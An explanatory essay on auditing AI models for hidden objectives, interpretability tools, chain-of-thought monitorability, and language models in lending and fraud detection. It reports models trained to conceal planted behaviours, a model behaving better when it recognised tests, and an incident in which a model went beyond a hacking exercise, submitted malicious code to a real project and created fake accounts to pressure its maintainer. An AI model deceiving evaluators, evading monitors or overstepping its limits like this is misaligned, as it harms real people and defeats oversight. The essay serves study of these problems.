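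Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped most on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. For that group, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models given the stronger concealment training, these tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

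Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four groups of models, but they helped with particular behaviours, such as expressing scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On an easy model with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active components related to AI governance and criticism of government. The investigator succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 with either of two prompting tools.

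The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Few of these results would reassure someone auditing a model that hides its behaviour well.

### Good evidence that the investigator did not use

Before the main test, Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools using a quicker test of whether a tool's output was informative about the planted behaviour. Doing well on the quicker test did not guarantee that a tool would help the investigator, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

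The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it without generated prompts. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools misled the investigator. When it read records of automated test conversations, it questioned the model itself only about a third as often, and half of these investigations tested ideas from the records, such as self-preservation, that hardly ever came up otherwise. The records still helped with some behaviours. The investigator recognized a model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts with the records, compared with 17 without them. But it recognized a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts with the records, compared with 60 without them. Honesty steering was worse, because it often made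 models report faults they did not have.

The investigator also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed components for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model wrote answers to fit the tests. For a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the investigator read an accurate description of the enthusiasm and called it sycophancy.

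Similarly, explanations raised the fraud analysts' confidence without improving their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim would class the quicker test as functionally grounded. The main test is closer to the real task but uses a language model, Haiku 4.5, in place of a human auditor. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve, so the ranking of the tools could change.

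### A known answer compared with a late one

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they know the right answer before the audit begins. They can therefore score every attempt, repeat the audit with another tool and measure how much that tool helps. They can't do this with an objective that a model developed by accident, because nobody can tell a failed audit from an audit of a harmless model.

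Fraud teams are somewhere in between. They can wait months to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and they never find out for the payments they block. But the labels they do get concern real fraud, and there are enough of them to test the model every month. A developer that overlooks a hidden objective has no equivalent of a cardholder who disputes a charge. It may learn of the problem only when the model does something harmful, and even then that one incident could have several causes.

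Planted objectives may also be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. An objective that emerges gradually over months of ordinary training could be spread more widely. This would probably hinder tools that read activations the most, so even their modest results may overstate how well they would detect such an objective.

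The scoring in *AuditBench* is also generous. The investigator is told that there is something to find, and it needs only one correct guess out of ten. A developer would not welcome a real audit in which nine of ten findings were false. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the success rates also don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. The scoring can also be too strict. Llama 3.3 had some odd habits before the experiment, and an investigator that correctly reported one of them would get no credit.

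Fraud researchers also test methods on planted patterns. Shahbazi and colleagues, for example, tested explanations against money-laundering patterns in synthetic data. Researchers can later check whether a method that finds planted patterns also finds real ones. Auditors of language models could in principle do the same using incidents that come to light after an audit, but they have very few confirmed cases so far.

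### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached its doubts about sparse autoencoders through a different kind of practical test. Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. The simplest method is a linear probe:

$$P(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

Here *a* is the list of activations for a request, and *w* and *b* are numbers fitted to examples that people have labelled. This is the same logistic regression that lenders use, with activations in place of credit features. It takes little compute, but it needs labelled examples, so the company has to know what it is looking for.

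A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions *d* in the space of activations and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them:

$$\hat a=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad\text{trained to minimize}\quad\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Each *f* is zero or positive and measures how active a component is, and *c* is a constant. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second term, weighted by *λ*, pushes most components to zero, so that people can try to name the few that remain active. A company can then build a probe from those components.

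Probes built from a few nameable sparse autoencoder features mostly disappointed the DeepMind team on unfamiliar data. In principle, such probes should be less likely than ordinary linear probes to learn accidental patterns. If all the harmful examples happened to be short, for instance, a linear probe might partly learn to detect short requests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders also gave poor results for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. One plausible reason is that the activations they reconstruct are approximate and lose information the task needs.

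Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, draws a more precise conclusion. Neel Nanda leads the DeepMind team, and in this talk he says that sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors do better. (A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change what a model does.)

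Nanda's view implies that sparse autoencoders should suit auditing better than most tasks, because an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know the concept in advance. The evidence from *AuditBench* is mixed. Sparse autoencoders suggested the right topic in the AI regulation case, but other tools did so more reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues used one set of sparse autoencoders on one main model, and their investigator sometimes ignored good leads, so the results don't refute Nanda's view. They do suggest that good leads are of limited use to an investigator who can't follow them up.

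Much of the interest in sparse autoencoders came from the belief that single neurons are unreadable because each one mixes unrelated concepts. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) questions this belief, having found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If so, auditors could perhaps read neurons directly, without training a sparse autoencoder. The finding doesn't show whether this would uncover more hidden objectives.

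### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability comes from an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test and those for a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

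This took one of the simplest methods available, and Nanda says attempts at near-complete understanding contributed nothing to it. His team now recommends what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "method minimalism". Researchers start with prompting, steering, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and try something more complex only if these fail. They may still follow their curiosity for a limited time. Nanda's team aims for two weeks, then looks for an objective task that would confirm the finding.

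The 8% figure calls for some caution because a steered model differs somewhat from the one the company will release. In *AuditBench*, honesty steering led to false admissions, which shows that steering can produce evidence of problems that don't exist. Subtracting a random vector of the same size is a natural placebo for this, as random features were for the fraud analysts. Still, Nanda's example is stronger evidence than those admissions because it concerns what the model did in the tests rather than what it said about itself.

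A critic whom other commenters call Richard had raised the objection about Newton and Darwin. He also thinks much AI safety research has given up on solving the whole problem and settled for small improvements, and that people may forget that solving it is even possible. He considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of this work, but another step in the same direction. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that not everyone believes safety depends on a deep theory of intelligence.

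*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and measured results side by side. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, while competing methods only need prompts. If every project must beat those methods, the surviving projects will be those that scored well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The post also criticizes tools that translate activations into text, because nobody can trace a description back to specific parts of the activations, and the description may be fabricated. This is a real concern for activation oracles, even though they were among the best tools of their kind in *AuditBench*.

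The DeepMind team doesn't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop, and it can't rule out that the work would succeed with more time and money. Nanda himself has become more pessimistic. He thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", according to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

*AuditBench* supports both sides to some extent. An auditor who needs a tool now should choose one that has helped an investigator find something, which currently means automated prompting. But text completion looked worthless until generated prompts were added, and then it became the best tool in the study. A team that dropped every method after one failed comparison would have dropped it. No tool helped much on the hardest models, so those who want a better basic understanding can fairly say that the practical methods have not solved the problem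 either. I expect the tests to be most useful for choosing among finished tools and least useful for deciding which ideas deserve several years of work.

### An incident nobody planted

In summer 2026, auditors had to explain an incident during a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

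Here the investigators could already see the behaviour and had to find its cause, which is the reverse of an auditing game. One possible cause was that the model mistook the real project for part of the simulation. AISI tested this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

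This is the method the journalists used on Rotterdam's welfare model. They changed one input and watched the result, which requires no access to a model's internals. The method makes a simple misunderstanding less likely as the cause, but doesn't show what the cause was. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour has improved.

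Incidents like this are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. The team used to aim for a full account of how networks work, built from nameable components. Lindsey writes that investigating such incidents often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation influenced it, and that these are natural questions for interpretability. Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so a model that behaves well in one kind of test may not do so elsewhere, which limits what any audit can establish from a handful of scenarios.

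Investigators of a real incident have no known correct explanation to compare theirs against. They can still test their explanation by using it to predict what the model will do in new variations of the scenario, and by checking whether changing the supposed cause in the activations changes the behaviour. An explanation that passes both tests is useful even if it is incomplete. One that merely sounds right is no better supported than a fraud explanation that analysts liked.

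### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies also use audits to argue that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It supports this claim with an audit, which it calls an alignment assessment, and three other kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

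METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

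This agreement is less reassuring than it may appear. If low capability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, that reason weakens as models become more capable, while the audits remain as uncertain as before. A bank that approved a credit model mainly because it made few loans would have the same problem when its lending grew.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not audit the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made small edits after hearing from the company and says that its own conclusions did not change. Readers have to take some of this on trust, as they do with the audits that online platforms pay for under the DSA.

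Anthropic has since improved the terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Besides reading the company's argument, evaluators with this access could plant a behaviour in a copy of a current model, without telling Anthropic's auditors which behaviour, and see whether the company's own methods find it.

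## Language models that make or explain decisions about people

Banks have begun to use general-purpose language models alongside their credit and fraud models. In some systems, a conventional model computes the score, and a language model only puts that model's feature attributions into words. In others, a language model investigates a case and recommends a decision. A language model can also read an application and score it, or rank applicants, without a conventional model. Scores and rankings produced this way are the hardest to explain, because there is no separate list of attributions to compare with the language model's account.

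### Putting attributions into words

A team at the Singapore bank OCBC describes a system for finding money mules in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. It works in five steps:

1. A model made of decision trees scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week. It uses about 280 features, such as the ratio of money received to money sent over the past 7, 30, 90 or 180 days.
2. Cases that score above 0.8 go to the analysts, who can investigate about 100 a week.
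3. TreeSHAP calculates the Shapley values for each case and keeps the ten largest, whether they raised or lowered the risk.
4. A language model receives the score and the ten features, with their values, their Shapley values and a plain description of each. It writes a short list of red flags with reasons.
5. An analyst reads the summary, investigates and decides. Confirmed cases go into the data for training later versions of the model.

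The team tested three language models on 20 alerts that analysts had already confirmed. Evaluators rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The model the bank chose averaged 4.20 for factual accuracy but 2.90 for completeness. The least accurate model averaged 2.55 for factual accuracy. The most common errors were overstating Shapley values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of money received to money sent.

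All 20 customers were mules, so the test could not show what the language model writes about an innocent customer. The instructions ask for red flags, and a model that follows them will probably find some. The team never compared analysts who had the summaries with analysts who didn't. Analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as worthwhile, but they had read the summaries, so this figure is a weak substitute for that comparison. If a persuasive summary leads an analyst to confirm a false alarm, the mistake counts as a success and enters the training data.

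One of the two published examples shows how a summary can go beyond the attributions. The language model wrote that the "entity" had been around for over 32 years, and that this and a recent surge in activity could indicate "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". The 32 years may be the customer's age, which was the most influential feature in the scoring model overall. Even if it is the account's age, a Shapley value gives no information about the customer's intentions.

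The analysts had found the earlier charts of Shapley values slow to read and preferred the summaries. But the bank already had a plain description of every feature, which it gave to the language model. It could have shown analysts the same descriptions in a short table, with each customer's values next to typical ones. Such a table can't exaggerate a number by a factor of ten, and a test of whether the prose helps would naturally compare the summaries with it.

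### A language model that investigates alerts

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* uses simulated mobile money payments to test a system that gives a language model more responsibility. A conventional model scores each payment, and a Llama 3.3 agent investigates those scoring between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent can look up the payment's details, the score with its five largest attributions, the other accounts that dealt with the sender and recipient, and the most similar past payments, both fraudulent and honest. It then classifies the payment as fraud or not fraud, or passes the case to a person, and writes its reasons.

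On 60 payments, half of them fraudulent, the agent was right 39 times. A rule that flagged every payment with a score above 0.5 as fraud was right 43 times. The agent departed from this rule in eight cases, each time clearing a payment the rule had flagged and giving a coherent explanation. Six of those eight payments were fraudulent.

In one case, someone withdrew 411,566.70 through an account that had started empty and had received money from nine senders. The agent called the score of 0.677 the strongest piece of evidence, but cleared the fraudulent payment because it resembled the nearest honest example more closely than the nearest fraudulent one. A developer can use the agent's record to find exactly where it went wrong, but only someone who already knows the payment was fraudulent can tell that the agent made a mistake.

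The result is weaker evidence against such agents than it seems. If each departure from the rule were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. The artificial fraud rate matters too, as it did in the first experiment with fraud analysts. In the full test data, only about 0.18% of payments with middling scores were frauds. At that rate, an agent that cleared the same shares of honest and fraudulent payments would spare about 665 honest customers in every 10,000 payments and let through about four extra frauds. This estimate is rough because it rests on eight cases, but the agent could be worth having if frauds were small and false alarms expensive.

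The agent never chose to pass a case to a person, so the study tested a rule that passed on cases where the agent contradicted a fairly decisive score. The rule caught two of the agent's errors and left 19 to take effect automatically, and it was tested on the same 60 cases used to design it. No fraud analysts took part, so it is also unknown whether the agent's notes would help a person making the final decision.

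### The model's own account as a legal reason

Suppose a lender gives the car loan applicant's credit file and covering letter to a language model, which rejects her application and writes that her card balances are too high. The lender could copy this reason into the rejection letter, but under US law it is acceptable only if the balances were a principal cause of the rejection.

A lender has less excuse for relying on a language model's stated reasons than on a loan officer's. The comparison is fair, since the law already accepts an officer's reasons even though people also misjudge why they decided something. But a lender can rerun the model on the same application with one fact changed, as often as it likes. It can't test an officer this way, because the officer would remember the original application.

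A self-explanation that the model writes after its decision can't have influenced that decision. A chain of thought comes before the decision and can influence it, but the model may also use information it never writes down.

### Experiments with hints

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was the likely cause. Claude mentioned relying on the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%.

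A reader of the other chains of thought would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint that had influenced it. In a loan application, the equivalent of the hint could be a remark about the applicant's pregnancy. The design of the experiment transfers to a lender's system, but the percentages don't, because both models are old by now and a hint in an exam question is an unusual kind of influence.

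*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines errors in language models' reasoning on grade-school math problems. The models often gave invalid reasoning with correct answers, and did so more often on harder problems, even though nobody was monitoring them or pressuring them to hide anything. A bank that checked only whether its decisions were right would miss such errors, which matter to an applicant who needs the reasons to correct her file.

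Much of the other research examines whether chains of thought are good enough for monitoring, which is an easier standard to meet. Monitorability is how well someone can identify a particular aspect of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs. But a monitor may need just one incriminating sentence, whereas a refusal letter has to name the most important factors and leave out any that had no effect.

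### Why chains of thought are becoming less informative

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chains of thought may be a fragile source of information, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Early results suggest that models would have difficulty hiding their reasoning, which is reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their chains of thought contained when asked to. Larger models were somewhat better at this, but further training after the initial stage made models worse at it.

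By November the outlook was less favourable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, studied models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning shows. The first ability improves as the base model, the version before any specialized training, gets better at predicting text, and also with some changes to the network's architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can increase the second, as can training on text that other models wrote. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

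The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March finding that more training after the initial stage was associated with less control. Both can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning has broader support. draganover (2026) collects evidence for it in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their models.

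The UK AI Security Institute similarly found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so. It also says that no other method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning. OpenAI reports lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models, in documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

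Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that makes a chain of thought more informative about the output that follows. The training doesn't specify which behaviours a monitor is looking for, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. It helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, but a lender would still have to test whether it makes the reasons given for refusing credit more accurate.

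Lending is probably a bad case for relying on chains of thought. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a finding that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they can't do without written reasoning. A capable model can probably judge a short loan application without writing anything, so any reasoning it does write need not include its real reasons.

### Free text has no fixed list of features

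Instead of relying on the model's own account of its decision, a lender might calculate Shapley values for the application. With a table of named features, the lender knows which values to replace and what to replace them with, but a covering letter doesn't make either clear. Suppose the applicant writes, "I have never missed a payment, and the collection on my file belongs to someone else." Deleting "never" changes the first claim to an admission of a missed payment, so an attribution method would give that word a large share of the decision, but the lender couldn't usefully give "never" as a reason in a refusal letter.

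Whole sentences make better units, but the lender still has to decide what to replace them with. Deleting a sentence can leave a letter that no applicant would write, and it isn't clear what an approved applicant would have written in its place. Facts can also be repeated. If the credit file and the letter both mention the collection, removing only one mention may change nothing, as with Shanklin and colleagues' factors that each trigger the whole penalty alone.

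The method also takes a lot of computation. A letter of 12 sentences has 4,096 combinations of sentences to keep or remove. Because language models can give different answers to the same text, the lender might need to run each version 20 times, for a total of 81,920 runs for one applicant. Testing only a sample of the combinations would reduce this number but add error.

One option is to use the language model only to turn the letter and the file into a table of named facts, which a conventional model then scores. Attribution works on that table, and the applicant can check the facts in it. But anything the table has no column for, such as a good explanation for a missed payment, no longer affects the score.

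### Changing one fact and comparing decisions

A lender can learn a lot without attributions by changing one fact in an application and running the model again. The journalists in Rotterdam did this with welfare records, and the UK AI Security Institute did it with a hacking scenario. For the car loan applicant, the lender would remove every mention of the collection, leave the rest of the application unchanged, and run both versions many times to allow for random variation. If the model approved her in 2 of 20 runs with the collection and 15 of 20 without it, the collection would clearly be a reason for the refusal, whatever the model had written about card balances.

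The same comparison across many applicants shows how the system behaves in general. Suppose a lender runs 200 applications with and without a mention of parental leave. Adding the mention turns 21 approvals into refusals and 3 refusals into approvals. When the lender runs the unchanged applications twice, about 3 decisions flip in each direction, so the mention causes about 18 refusals. If hardly any of the reasons given for the 21 new refusals mention the leave, the model's explanations fail as they did in the hint experiment, by leaving out something that affected the decision.

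Some changes to the input should not affect the model's decision, so any effect is a warning sign. The lender can reword a letter without altering its facts or, if the model ranks several people at once, shuffle the order in which they appear. The lender can also test the model's stated reasons. If the model gives card balances as the reason for refusals, the lender can lower the balances in the files and check whether the refusals stop.

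Used this way, the model's explanation is a list of facts that may have affected the decision, which the lender checks before writing the letter. The list may leave out the fact that mattered, and the lender may not think to check it either. An auditor looking for a language model's hidden objectives has the same difficulty, though a loan file contains far fewer possibilities than a model's behaviour in general. Some facts are also hard to change fully because other details can reveal them. Removing an applicant's sex from a form achieves little if her first name and her women's football club remain.

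### The gap in US bank guidance

The duty to give accurate reasons has no exception for language models, so a bank that can't establish why its language model refused someone can't lawfully use it for that decision. However, SR 26-2, the April 2026 guidance on how banks should check their models, excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion applies regardless of what is at stake for the customer. If a US bank used a system like OCBC's, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the language model that describes its scores. If a language model made the decision alone, the guidance wouldn't cover any part of the system.

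A bank's own risk management should still guide its controls for any tools the guidance doesn't cover, according to a passage quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about agentic AI themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the regulators.

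In April, the OCC and the other bank regulators said they would "in the near future" ask for public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published that request as of early December 2026.

Meanwhile, the OCC acted alone on 4 November, giving its examiners a framework for judging how banks use "Super Intelligence", the government's new term for AI. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and its examples of use include credit decisions and fraud detection. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. But the framework lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it assesses a use, and acknowledges that a system's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain.

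The OCC suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, and that a simple agent allowed to start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This is sensible for most drafting, but a bank could use it to classify written summaries of fraud alerts as low-risk because an analyst still makes the decision. The OCBC team warns that its summaries may influence analysts' judgment. To find out how much, an examiner would have to ask for a comparison the team didn't make.
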